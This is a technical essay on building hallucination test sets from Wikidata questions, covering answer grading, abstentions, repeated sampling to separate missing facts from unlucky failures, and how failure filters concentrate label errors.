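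The streaming-device maker Roku moved from Los Gatos to San Jose in 2019, and Li found that Wikidata still had the old address. Headquarters values are risky in general. In Li's spot checks, only a quarter of them were correct, compared with all of the river mouths. Checks on ranks and end dates can't catch the error if no editor has recorded the move. If the triple stayed in the pool, a model that answered "San Jose" would be right, but the failure filter would count the answer as wrong and keep the question. A builder could instead correct the gold answer and keep the triple, but would then have to grade the model's reply again before counting it as a failure.

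## How do you decide that an answer is wrong?

If a grader accepts a reply that doesn't match the gold answer, the test set loses a question, but the builder can draw another from the pool. Rejecting a right answer does more damage, because the failure filter then keeps a question the model answered correctly. Most simple graders make this second mistake often.

### Comparing the text

The strictest method is exact match. A program lowercases the reply and the gold answer, strips punctuation and words such as "the", and checks whether the two are identical. Yuan and colleagues also convert dates to one format and look for numbers together with their units, so "500 km" and "500 kilometers" both count but "500" doesn't. Exact match still rejects "UK" when the gold answer is "Great Britain".

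Adding Wikidata's aliases as gold answers fixes many such cases, provided an editor has entered the alias. It doesn't help when the reply is more precise than the gold answer. If Wikidata gives someone's birthplace as New York City and the model replies "Brooklyn", the reply may well be right, but it would be marked wrong because a borough isn't an alias of its city.

Models also tend to answer in sentences, which exact match rejects. Yuan and colleagues therefore ran a second check that accepts any reply containing a gold answer, which raised some models' scores sharply. MPT-7B, a small model without chat training, scored 3.45% by exact match and 30.35% by this looser rule when the prompt included no example answers. GPT-4 went from 58.60% to 64.65%. The looser rule can accept wrong answers, such as "It was Milan, not Rome" when the gold answer is "Rome".

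Edit distance counts how many single characters must be added, removed or replaced to turn one text into another. Allowing a small distance accepts misspelled answers, but it can also accept wrong ones, since "Austria" is only two edits from "Australia". Years are worse, because 1810 and 1816 differ by one character. The same small limit would reject "UK" as a match for "United Kingdom", which is twelve edits away.

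Embedding similarity is meant to compare meanings instead. A small model turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning, and the grader accepts a reply if the similarity exceeds a threshold, which is 0.6 in HalluHunter. This can match two names that share no letters, but it can also accept a reply that is related to the right answer but wrong. For example, "1879" is close in meaning to "14 March 1879", so it may pass even if the question asked for the full date. Raising the threshold would catch more of these replies but would also reject more right answers with unusual wording.

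The last option is to give a language model the question, the gold answer and the reply, and ask it to grade the reply. The best-known instructions for such a judge come from *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions written by people. The judge accepts "San Francisco" for "San Francisco, California" if the question asks for a city. It also accepts the misspelling "Hyoong Won Choong" for "Hyung Won Chung".

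Even these instructions don't settle how to grade an incomplete date. A reply with only the right year omits part of the gold answer without contradicting it, which fits their definition of "not attempted". In one of their checks, though, the judge marked such replies incorrect. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a cleaned-up version of the set, corrected some gold dates that were either more precise or less precise than the question required. Someone working from Wikidata can avoid the problem by asking "In what year" and comparing only years.

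### HalluHunter's comparison of five graders

*Identifying the Achilles' Heel* tested five graders on the same 500 replies to open questions. Three annotators first compared each reply with its gold answer and found that 238 didn't match. The last two columns below follow from the published percentages:

| Grader | Precision | Recall | Replies marked wrong | Right answers among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
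| Shared words | 61.7% | 100% | 386 | 148 |
| Edit distance | 72.6% | 99.2% | 325 | 89 |
| Word embeddings | 72.8% | 91.2% | 298 | 81 |
| Sentence embeddings | 78.2% | 97.9% | 298 | 65 |
| ChatGPT as judge | 100% | 65.5% | 156 | 0 |

Recall here is the share of wrong answers that the grader caught, and precision is the share of replies it marked wrong that really were wrong. The recall of 97.9% confirms that these measures are for detecting wrong answers, because it matches 233 of the 238 wrong answers and no whole number out of the 262 right answers gives that figure.

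Of the 298 answers that sentence embeddings flagged as errors, 65 (about 22%) were right. HalluHunter uses this grader because it misses very few errors, which is sensible if people check everything it flags, as the design calls for. But if the grader were used as an automatic failure filter, more than a fifth of the answers it kept as failures would be correct.

The share would be higher for a better model. Let w be the share of the model's answers that are wrong, d the share of wrong answers that the grader catches, and f the share of right answers that it rejects. Then

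precision = w × d / (w × d + (1 − w) × f)

Sentence embeddings flagged 97.9% of the wrong answers as wrong, but also 65 of the 262 correct ones (24.8%). In the sample, 47.6% of the answers were wrong, which gives the published precision of 78.2%. If a model got only 20% of its answers wrong and the grader's error rates stayed the same, precision would be just under 50%, so about half of the questions kept would be ones the model had answered correctly.

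The same rates also affect HalluHunter's accuracy scores. The nine models it tested averaged 37.4% on open questions before the search for weak spots began. If the grader rejected a quarter of the right answers there too, their real average was about 48%.

ChatGPT, in a version from June 2023, had the opposite fault. It accepted 82 of the 238 wrong answers but never rejected a right one. That makes it the better of the two graders for filtering failures, even though its combined score in the paper is lower (79.2 against 87.0). A builder with a large pool can do without a third of the failures, but the lost third may not be random. A lenient grader probably accepts near misses, such as a neighbouring town, and rejects the cruder errors. And although all 156 answers it rejected were wrong, the true share of right answers among its rejections could still be about 2%.

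### How accurate newer judges are

Recent studies mostly report scores above 90% for judges on short factual answers. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) reports 92% in a small check. In *ListQA* (2026), the open model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with human graders on 92.8% of 3,313 items from lists that three recent models wrote.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, found higher accuracy on PopQA, whose questions also come from Wikidata triples. Judges from Llama-3.3-70B to GPT-5 were right about 96% to 99.7% of the time. But each reply in that test either gave the gold answer or named something else entirely, so the judges faced few borderline cases like Brooklyn.

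A judge can be accurate overall and still cause a serious problem for a failure filter, because many of the answers it marks wrong may be right. For SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with only two of the grades. They also had a person answer 1,000 random questions from the set, and the judge marked 56 of those answers wrong. When they checked the 56 by hand, 15 were right. Those 15 were only 1.5% of all the answers but 27% of those marked wrong.

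Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, measured both kinds of mistake directly. Annotators looked up the facts behind 384 answers to general-knowledge questions without seeing the gold answers. The results for five graders were roughly:

| Grader | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 82% | 1% |
| Reply contains a gold answer | 28% | 6% |
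| BEM, a model trained to spot equivalent answers | 15% | 40% |
| Language model, right-or-wrong verdict | 20% | 3% |
| FactForm, their own method | 8% | 7% |

The 20% for the language model looks much worse than the other studies suggest, but part of it comes from label errors. Many of the rejected answers were true but missing from the list of gold answers, and a judge that is given only that list will repeat these errors.

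FactForm accepts any reply that matches a gold answer, unless the reply also makes a false statement about what was asked. It has a language model compare all other replies with Wikipedia passages retrieved using only the question. FactForm cost about $0.0034 per answer, compared with $0.0008 for an ordinary judge, so using it to regrade all 12,619 wrong answers that Huang and colleagues collected from Llama2-7B would cost about $43.

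In an earlier sample of 624 answers, a judge that saw only the gold answers accepted 5 wrong answers and rejected 66 correct ones. Extra checking is therefore most useful for the answers a judge rejects, which are also the only ones the filter keeps.

Some replies are hard for any judge to grade. Haas and colleagues graded each reply ten times and read those whose verdicts varied most. Many added information to a correct answer or gave an approximate number. One reply gave 180 as the number of stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify in an hour, while the gold answer was 200. For numeric questions, they wrote an acceptable range into the gold answer, and this change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4.

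*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) instead adds a fourth grade, "unknown", for cases where the judge can't tell whether the reply and the gold answer agree, and reports that this made grading more accurate. A failure filter should drop such cases. When Feng and colleagues gave judges the option of not deciding, between 79% and 89% of the answers left undecided turned out to be right.

A judge may also overrule the gold answer when it conflicts with what the judge learned in training. Lee and colleagues replaced gold answers with false ones and told the judges to grade against them. On PopQA, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.0% to 70.9% when the replacement was a random name or thing of the same type, while GPT-5's fell only from 99.7% to 99.3%. *Task Matters* (2025) suggests that the problem may grow with stronger models, but it infers this from how GPT-5.2 handled conflicting information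 in other tasks, so the direct test of GPT-5 is better evidence. Lee and colleagues also found less trouble with little-known people than with famous ones, so the problem may be smaller for test sets of obscure facts.

When filtering for questions the model gets wrong, a judge that uses its own information as well as the Wikidata answer can accidentally remove a bad question. If Wikidata still lists Roku in Los Gatos and the model says San Jose, a judge whose information includes the move may accept the reply, and the question is dropped. This is a poor safeguard, because the same judge could accept a false answer when its own information is wrong.

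### What to do with "I don't know"

Test builders treat abstentions in at least three ways. HalluHunter counts them as wrong because it tests which facts a model can produce. KGHaluBench, the test by Robertson and colleagues, gives an abstention one point out of three and excludes it when calculating how often a model misdescribes the subject of a question. SimpleQA puts abstentions in a separate class, "not attempted".

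Suppose that five models answer the question about the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago, where the gold answer is El Cerro del Aripo. The table applies each rule to a single short question and treats a reply as a failure if it earns no credit and isn't classed as "not attempted":

| Reply | HalluHunter | KGHaluBench | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| "El Cerro del Aripo" | Right | Right | Right |
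| "Pierrepont Hill" | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| "Maybe Pierrepont Hill, but I'm not sure" | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| "A mountain in the Northern Range" | Failure | Failure | Not attempted |
| "I don't know" | Failure | Partial credit | Not attempted |
| **Failures** | **4** | **3** | **2** |

The fourth reply is true but doesn't name the mountain. KGHaluBench counts a missing fact as incorrect, whereas SimpleQA requires a contradiction.

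Abstentions can make up most of a test set if the builder counts them as failures, as Bang and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed. The same would happen with Claude Sonnet 4, which abstained on 49.40% of KGHaluBench's questions. Of its replies, 13.01% failed the first check, which tests whether the reply describes the right person or thing. Counting abstentions as wrong would produce about 56 failures per 100 questions at that stage, 49 of them abstentions.

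SimpleQA's rule suits a hallucination set best because it separates abstentions from false answers. The abstentions are still worth storing as their own group, because researchers can use them to test whether an editing method adds a fact that the model didn't give.

SimpleQA's "incorrect" class is still a little too broad for this purpose because it includes hedged guesses, such as the third reply in the table, which the model doesn't state as fact. A builder can add a fourth class for hedged wrong answers, or at least label them.

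HalluHunter prompts the model to reply with only a word or phrase, which leaves little room to decline. Some of the false answers it collects may therefore be guesses that the model wouldn't have offered in an ordinary conversation. A prompt for a hallucination set should say that "I don't know" is an acceptable reply.

Judges need clear instructions about abstentions too. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean set modelled on SimpleQA, found that the original instructions led the judge to choose "not attempted" too often, for instance when a reply was irrelevant or had broken down into meaningless text. On one model's replies, the judge and human experts agreed about "not attempted" versus "incorrect" only 75.27% of the time. With examples of these cases added to the instructions, agreement rose to 97.58%.

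## Does one wrong answer show that the model lacks the fact?

One wrong answer is weak evidence that the model lacks the fact. A language model can fail a question and then answer it correctly on the next try, because it chooses its words partly at random or because the question is worded differently. A test set built by asking each question once and keeping the failures therefore includes some facts that the model can produce. On a retest, the model's score rises above zero even if nobody has corrected anything.

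### HalluEditBench's own rewordings

The models in HalluEditBench score 0% on the original questions before any edit. Huang and colleagues also gave the unedited models reworded questions about the same facts, and they scored above 0%. Huang and colleagues conclude that whether a model hallucinates depends partly on how the question is asked. The scores appear only in a chart, so exact figures have to come from the released data.

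Some of these right answers could be guesses. Random guessing would score about 50% on the yes-or-no questions and 25% on the four-option multiple-choice questions. The multiple-choice questions may be even easier to guess, because Huang and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to put the correct answer first. In the printed examples about Ford, Leonardo da Vinci and Fiat, option A is always correct. Unless Huang and colleagues shuffled the options later, a model that tends to choose A would do well without having any of the facts.

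The yes-or-no questions come in pairs. One asks whether Giovanni Agnelli founded Fiat, and the other asks the same about "Vincenzo", Llama3-8B's wrong answer. A model that always answers yes gets the first right and the second wrong, so giving credit only when both replies are right would be safer.

Paraphrases are the best test of the three because they don't give the model answer options. "Who is the founder of Fiat?" means the same as "Who was Fiat founded by?" If a model gets only the first one right, the clumsy wording of the second is a more likely cause of its failure than a missing fact.

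### Four grades of knowledge

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) used four grades instead of right and wrong. They tested PaLM 2-S, a Google model without chat training, on EntityQuestions, a set of questions made from Wikidata triples. They put each question to the model in ten prompts, each with four different worked examples of similar questions. For each prompt, they collected one answer at temperature 0 and 16 at temperature 0.5, which lets the model vary its answers, for a total of 170 answers per question.

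| Grade | Answers at temperature 0 | Answers at temperature 0.5 | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All right | Not considered | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some right | Not considered | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | None right | Some right | 17% |
| Unknown | None right | None right | 36% |

One MaybeKnown question asks for the capital of Toledo District, in Belize. At temperature 0, the model answered "Belmopan" after some sets of worked examples and, correctly, "Punta Gorda" after others.

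Suppose a builder had asked this model each question once, at temperature 0. The failure filter would have kept every Unknown and WeaklyKnown question, plus the MaybeKnown questions that the model got wrong with that prompt. Together, these would make up between 53% and 76% of the pool. Unknown questions were 36% of the pool, so between a third and a half of the questions kept would be about facts that the model could produce at least once in 170 tries.

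One success in 170 can be luck, though, especially when few answers are plausible. When asked what kind of work Scott McGrew does, the model gave "film director", "actor" and "musician" as well as the gold answer, "journalist". A later result suggests that WeaklyKnown facts are closer to Unknown than to MaybeKnown. After Gekhman and colleagues trained the model briefly on other questions of all four grades, it correctly answered 98.0% of the HighlyKnown test questions, 67.6% of the MaybeKnown, 14.1% of the WeaklyKnown and 1.8% of the Unknown. MaybeKnown facts do the most harm in a set of failures.

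*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) still uses these grades and sets aside some HighlyKnown facts to measure how much a model forgets during training. Tests of knowledge editing could do the same. If an edited model fails to produce a fact that it always produced before, the edit is a more likely cause than chance.

### Ignorance and failed recall

In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) looked for wrong answers about facts that a model demonstrably has. They asked Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 questions from the general-knowledge sets TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Each model answered every question six times, once at temperature 0 and five times at 0.5. If all six answers were wrong, they classed the error as ignorance. If all six were right, they changed the prompt and asked again.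 They left out facts with mixed results.

The mildest change to the prompt was a request for answers that are "entirely factual and precise". Another prompt described a student, Bob, who only needs a passing grade on a test, and the most misleading one began with three wrong answers to other questions. Under the two milder prompts, the models missed 4% to 6% of the well-known facts from TriviaQA and 8% to 14% of those from Natural Questions. After the three wrong answers, they missed 11% to 24% across the two sets. With the mildest prompt, Mistral changed its answer for the location of the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific.

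Some of these misses may be grading errors, because the models could write only five tokens and had to match the gold answer exactly. The mildest prompt also had one worked example instead of three, which may have led to wordier replies.

Simhi and colleagues then tried to correct both kinds of error by adding an instruction to be factual "regardless of any issues in the text". This fixed 9% to 51% of the errors on facts the models had, but only 0.8% to 3.2% of the errors classed as ignorance. The researchers infer that a model that lacks a fact needs an outside source, while better prompting may be enough when the model has the fact.

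The contrast is convincing, but the larger figures probably overstate the instruction's effect. The model had produced these facts six times out of six and then missed them under one particular prompt, so almost any further change to the prompt would bring back some of the right answers. Other phrasings of the instruction worked just as well, which fits this explanation. Testing a neutral sentence of the same length in place of the instruction would have shown how much of the improvement came from the instruction itself.

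### Facts that are stored but hard to bring out

Even a long run of wrong answers doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions made from Wikidata triples, using Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The paper also trained a simple classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones by the model's internal activity, and added the gold answer to the candidates by hand where it was missing. On 9% of all the questions, or about one in six of those with no right sample, the classifier ranked the gold answer above every wrong one although the model had never produced it.

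One question was who makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" only 0.01. The classifier, a separate program trained on other facts, ranked "Volvo Buses" first. This means that Gemma's internal activity contains some information about the answer, but there may be no question that would get Gemma to give it.

In the same experiment, the three models answered 21.2% of the questions correctly on average at temperature 0, but 44.3% of the questions had at least one right answer among 1,000 samples. So if a test set kept only the questions a model got wrong at temperature 0, the model would have answered about 29% of them correctly at least once in the samples, though some of those answers were lucky guesses.

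In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) applied the distinction to 13 models, some of them much larger, and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model usually supplied it after reading the passage that leads up to it in the Wikipedia article. They counted it as recalled only if the model, without the passage, usually answered each of four questions correctly, including two that asked for the fact in reverse. "Usually" meant in more than half of eight sampled answers.

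GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, yet they failed to recall between a quarter and a third when they had to answer immediately. Recall was worst for obscure facts. For the least-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages, Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts but could recall only 63.3% of those; for the most-visited fifth, the figures were 99.5% and 84.6%. Small models, by contrast, lacked many of the facts. The smallest Gemma3 model, with 1 billion parameters (internal weights), had failed to store 85% of them, and the largest, with 27 billion, had failed to store 23%.

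HalluEditBench's models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so they probably lack many of the facts they get wrong. In a set made from a leading model's failures, the model may lack a much smaller share of the facts. The Wikipedia passages probably make models seem to store somewhat more facts than they do, since a passage of about 100 words can contain clues. Calderon and colleagues did try to exclude facts that a model could guess.

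Reasoning, where a model writes intermediate text before it answers, recovers many of these facts. Calderon and colleagues found that it recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that models built for reasoning had failed to recall. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models that can answer with or without reasoning. Even with 100 tries per question, the models found right answers to more questions with reasoning than without it.

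In one experiment, researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the repeated words "Let me think." Its accuracy on EntityQuestions still rose from 45.7% without reasoning to 55.4%. If a builder had kept only the questions the model got wrong with reasoning off, the model would have answered at least about 18% of them correctly after this meaningless text, according to the bound used earlier for editing methods, (A − p) / (1 − p). Full reasoning raised accuracy further, partly because the model recalled related facts before answering.

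Prompts that encourage more reasoning help less when a model already reasons. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that adding "think step-by-step" raised GPT-OSS-20B's scores by only 1.1 and 1.3 points on two question sets. The setting to record for a test set is therefore whether reasoning was on or off.

### How the filter selects bad luck

The size of the problem follows from a short calculation. Suppose that a model answers a question correctly with probability p each time someone asks it. One wrong answer puts the question in the test set, which happens with probability 1 − p. The probability that the model fails the first time and succeeds the second time is p(1 − p). If E stands for the average over the pool, the unchanged model's expected score on the questions it has just failed is

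score = E[p(1 − p)] / E[1 − p]

Take a pool of 1,000 facts in which 60% have p = 0.9 and 40% have p = 0.05:

| | 600 facts with p = 0.9 | 400 facts with p = 0.05 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong the first time, so kept | 60 | 380 | 440 |
| Right when asked again | 54 | 19 | 73 |

The filter keeps 440 facts, or 44%, that the model got wrong. When asked again, the model gets 73 of them right, or about 17%, because of regression to the mean. An editing method that did nothing would therefore seem to have corrected about 17% of the model's hallucinations.

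Asking for more than one wrong answer shrinks the effect quickly. With n wrong answers, (1 − p)ⁿ replaces 1 − p in both halves of the formula:

| Wrong answers required | Facts kept out of 1,000 | Unchanged model's next score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 440 | 16.6% |
| 2 | 367 | 6.4% |
| 3 | 344 | 5.1% |
| 5 | 310 | 5.0% |

The second answer removes most of the remaining facts that the model usually gets right, because a fact with p = 0.9 has only a 1% chance of being answered wrong twice. The score then levels off at 5%, the true success rate on the facts that are left. Real pools also contain facts with intermediate values of p, which take more rounds to remove. A fact with p = 0.5 remains after two rounds 25% of the time and after five rounds about 3% of the time.

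Repeating a question is better for cleaning a whole test set than for determining whether the model lacks a particular fact. If a model gets a fact right on 45% of tries, it would still give five wrong answers in a row about 5% of the time.

### Why temperature 0 doesn't solve it

At temperature 0, replies to the same prompt shouldn't vary, so every p is either 0 or 1. That makes p(1 − p) zero for every fact, and the unchanged model scores 0% on the second try, as it does in HalluEditBench.

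But the builder has still, in effect, drawn one wording at random from many and kept the fact if the model got that wording wrong. If p is now the share of reasonable wordings to which the model's temperature-0 answer is right, the same formula gives the expected score on a newly drawn wording. In practice, PaLM 2-S switched between right and wrong at temperature 0 on 23% of the questions (the MaybeKnown facts) when only the worked examples in the prompt changed.

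Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between questions close to Wikipedia's wording and questions in more natural language. This is consistent with the point above, because they compared the overall spread of scores. A model can have the same average on two wordings while failing different facts on each, and a failure filter depends on which facts the model fails.

In an editing test, a model that scores 0% on the original questions before editing may therefore still answer some paraphrases correctly. Even on the original questions, the text that ICE adds to the prompt, or another method's change to the weights, could change a borderline answer from wrong to right for reasons unrelated to the corrected fact. A researcher could measure this effect by using the same method to insert an unrelated fact and then asking the original question again.

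### Several tries, several wordings and a control

A builder can remove most of the selection effect by asking each question up to five times and dropping it at the first right answer. It is best to change the wording each time, since repeating one wording doesn't show how the model would answer another. The new wordings need the same check for altered meaning as the original questions. If the builder stores every reply, later users can apply a stricter rule or separate facts the model never produced from those it sometimes produced.

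The control is a second test of the untouched model on the final set, with the same wordings, grader, temperature and reasoning setting as the edited model's test. Temperature alone can change the score. In *Inside-Out*, a randomly chosen sample was right 13.3% of the time, compared with 21.2% for the temperature-0 answer. The control has to be a new run because the set contains only questions that the model got wrong the first time, so its original replies would score 0%. If the untouched model scores 17% on the new run and the edited one scores 30%, the method has gained 13 points, not 30.

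The cost is modest if each new round repeats only the questions that the model has failed so far. For a pool of 20,000 questions with the mix in the worked example, the five rounds take 20,000, 8,800, 7,340, 6,871 and 6,517 answers, or about 49,500 in total, which is two and a half times as many as asking once. A control on 2,000 survivors in five wordings adds 10,000 answers. At the $0.0008 per answer that Feng and colleagues paid for an ordinary judge, grading everything would cost about $48, plus the cost of running the model. The filter would keep about 6,200 questions instead of 8,800, so a builder with a small pool may need to collect more triples.

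Finer grading costs more. Collecting 170 answers for each of the 20,000 questions would mean 3.4 million in total, and Calderon and colleagues spent about $500 to profile one leading model on their 2,150 facts. That expense makes sense for research into why models fail, but five tries and a control should be enough for an editing test.

Asking a question repeatedly can't remove a label error. Because the label gives Roku's old address, a model that names the right city will be marked wrong every time, however the question is worded.

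## How many of the kept questions are errors in the data?

The share of kept questions that are errors in the data depends mainly on how much the model knows. If 3% of the gold answers in a pool are wrong, label errors can make up about 6% of the questions that a mediocre model fails and about 61% of those that an excellent model fails. Experiments on photographs confirm that selecting the items a model fails also selects label errors, which sometimes outnumber the sound items. There is less evidence on Wikidata questions, but in the closest thing to a direct test, about a quarter of the questions that all six models failed were faulty.

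### The arithmetic

When Li checked the founding year of Makran Medical College in Pakistan, Wikidata had 2015 and Wikipedia had 2017. If Wikipedia is right, a model that correctly answers 2017 is marked wrong. A model that hasn't learned the year will probably miss 2015 too, so the question is likely to be kept either way. A question with a correct gold answer is kept only if the model gets it wrong, so the filter raises the share of questions with wrong gold answers. Grading errors accumulate in the same way.

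Let π be the share of label errors in the pool, c the share of those errors that survive the filter, and f the share of all questions that survive. The share of label errors among the survivors is then

π × c / f

Take a pool of 1,000 questions, 30 of them with a wrong gold answer (π = 3%). A model that answers 90% of the other 970 correctly fails 97 of them. If all 30 label errors survive as well (c = 1), the set has 127 questions, and 24% of them are label errors. The table repeats the calculation for a weaker and a stronger model, and for a pool in which only half of the label errors survive:

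| Model's accuracy on correctly labelled questions | Sound questions kept | Label errors among survivors, c = 1 | Label errors among survivors, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 485 | 6% | 3% |
| 90% | 97 | 24% | 13% |
| 98% | 19 | 61% | 44% |

In the c = 1 column, every row has the same number of label errors, and only the number of sound questions shrinks.

How close c comes to 1 depends on the kind of error. A question with a plainly false year as its gold answer will nearly always be kept, but one whose gold answer is only one of several right answers will be kept less often. The Cinémathèque de Tanger, a cinema in Morocco, had three founders, so a model that knew all three and named one at random would match a single gold answer a third of the time. A model can also match an outdated gold answer if its training data is equally old.

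Since c can't exceed 1, the share of errors among the kept questions can't exceed π / f. Builders can count the model's failures to get f, so they need only a rough guess at π, the share of errors in the original pool, to estimate this limit. For HalluEditBench f is unknown, but at the 66% failure rate that Yang and colleagues found for Llama-2-7b-chat, a pool with 3% label errors would lead to at most about 4.5% among the kept questions. HalluEditBench is probably fairly clean because it used small models, which fail often. A leading model of 2026 would fail fewer questions, so repeating the procedure with one would produce a much larger share of errors from the same triples.

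Asking each question several times also raises the share of label errors among the kept questions, because it removes sound questions but not label errors. In the earlier example of 1,000 sound facts, the filter kept 440 when it required one wrong answer and 310 when it required five. If the pool also held 31 label errors, again about 3%, they would make up 6.6% of the kept questions in the first case and 9.1% in the second.

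### Photographs that people labelled again

The most thorough measurements come from images. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used ImageNet, a collection of photographs, each labeled as one of 1,000 kinds of object. Two earlier teams had people relabel its 50,000 validation images, so Guo could apply a failure filter using the original labels and count how many of the kept images were mislabeled. The filters were public image classifiers, programs that name what is in a picture.

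According to the newer relabelling, ReImageNet, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. A single classifier, ResNet-50, failed about a quarter of the images, and 28% of those had a wrong label. All 66 classifiers in the main group failed the same 1,892 images. Of the 1,833 with a clear result in ReImageNet, 61% had a wrong label. Under the older relabelling, ReaL, the figure is 69%. The two relabellings disagree on 14% of all images, so the exact figures are uncertain, but under both, the share of wrong labels rises steeply among images that more classifiers failed.

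The published counts imply that only about a fifth of the mislabelled images survived all 66 classifiers, so c was far below 1. Mislabelled images still made up 61% of those kept, because just 1.6% of the correctly labelled images survived. Filtering raises the share of label errors whenever they pass more often than sound items do, and here they passed about 12 times as often.

Few of the surviving images would be useful in a hard test. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object in which no classifier named anything that was there. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, so a classifier could reasonably have named a different one. When Guo gave the classifiers eight new crops of each surviving image, they produced the original label only 0.7% of the time.

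Guo also compared the filter with a common method for finding label errors, which ranks images by the classifiers' confidence in the given label. Among the lowest-confidence images, 58% had wrong labels, compared with 61% in an equally large group kept by the filter. A strict failure filter therefore finds label errors about as well as a method designed to find them, but a builder who uses the filter keeps those errors in the test set instead of removing them.

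Each time the number of surviving images halved, the share with wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.4. A curve fitted to this pattern predicted the results for two other families of classifiers on the same images to within 2.4 percentage points on average. It was less accurate on ImageNet-V2, a later collection made by the same procedure, where it predicted 46% wrong labels among the images that all 66 classifiers failed, but a separate human relabelling found 67%. In CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images, only 0.8% of labels are wrong, yet about half of the images that passed the strictest filters were mislabelled, in one case 7 of 13. Some of those classifiers were right about 99% of the time, so this is the closest real case to the bottom row of the table above.

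A further test used VQA v2, a set of questions about pictures with ten people's answers to each. Guo called the official answer disputed if fewer than half of them gave it. The official answer was disputed for 19% of all the questions, a median of 44% of those that a given model failed, and 66% of those that all six models failed. A disputed answer may still be right, like one of several right answers to a Wikidata question. These results suggest that a failure filter also collects questions with several right answers.

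### When people check after the filter

Some published sets don't show the effect. ImageNet-A contains photographs that ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong and that people then selected as clear pictures of single objects. An annotator working for Guo checked 200 of them without seeing any model's answer and reached a verdict on 140, of which 10% had a wrong label (95% interval 5% to 16%). That is no worse than ImageNet as a whole. The other 60 were unclear, so the error rate across all 200 could be anywhere from 7% to 37%, depending on how many of those 60 are mislabeled. AdVQA, a set of questions that had fooled models, had fewer disputed answers than VQA v2 (10.5% against 19.2%). It excludes questions that annotators judged invalid.

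Human checking after the filter most likely explains both results, but a light check isn't enough. ImageNet-Hard removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were faulty. About half of the set comes from ImageNet, and 32% of those images had no correct label among the accepted answers, judging by ReImageNet's labels.

Correcting these labels hardly changed the ranking of models. On the ImageNet-Hard images that do contain an ImageNet object, the best model's accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, and no model in the top ten moved more than two places. The best model was right on 26% of the images originally marked as failures and wrong on 13% of those marked correct, and these corrections nearly cancelled out. Label errors therefore do less harm to a ranking of models than to a study of why one model fails, which is a common use for a set of failures.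 They may not lower the score at all in an editing test, because a method that makes a model place Roku's headquarters in Los Gatos earns full credit even though that label is wrong.

All these results are about images, and a language model's errors about dates and founders could follow a different curve. Guo mentions a companion study of text benchmarks' answer keys, but it was still in preparation in November 2026.

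### Li's audit of Wikidata questions

Li audited the Wikidata questions in the three hardest of the seven tiers and made 119 changes: 64 rewordings, 51 replacements and 4 corrected gold answers. That is 35% of the 341 Wikidata questions that the appendix lists in those tiers. The paper gives the number of audited questions as 557, which would make the share about 21%, but 557 is the number of Wikidata questions in all seven tiers.

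Neither percentage is a rate of label errors. The rewordings added details to ambiguous names, and Li replaced some questions for variety, because the Wikidata questions in the top two tiers asked only for founding years. Counting only the four corrections would give a rate of about 1%, which is surely too low, since some of the replaced questions also had false gold answers.

Li gives the number of corrected questions as four in one place and five in another, but reports that all of them moved from the seventh tier to the fifth. A question is in the seventh tier if none of six reference models answers it correctly, and in the fifth if Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion parameters, does. The corrected questions had looked too obscure for any model because the larger models' correct answers were marked wrong against false gold answers.

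More useful numbers appear in Li's records of the search for replacements. In each round, Li drew new facts from Wikidata, put the questions to the six reference models, and then looked up the hardest ones on the web. This amounts to a failure filter followed by an audit of the survivors. The records for rounds five to nine cover every question that all six models failed:

| Rounds | Usable questions | Failed by all six models | Faulty when checked |
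|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 484 | 57 | 18 |
| 7 and 9 (most reliable relations only) | 201 | 30 | 1 |
| 8 | 92 | 11 | 4 |
| **Total** | **777** | **98** | **23** |

The filter kept 12.6% of the questions, and 23% of those were faulty. If it kept every faulty question in the pool, then 23 of the pool's 777 questions were faulty, or 3.0%. These figures almost match the middle row of the worked example, partly by luck. Li's records for these rounds don't include a check of the questions that some model answered correctly, so the pool's true rate was probably higher. The web check also rejected questions with ambiguous names, which aren't strictly label errors.

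The choice of relations had the largest effect on the share of faulty questions. In the two rounds that used only the most reliable relations, one question out of 30 was faulty, compared with nearly a third in rounds five and six.

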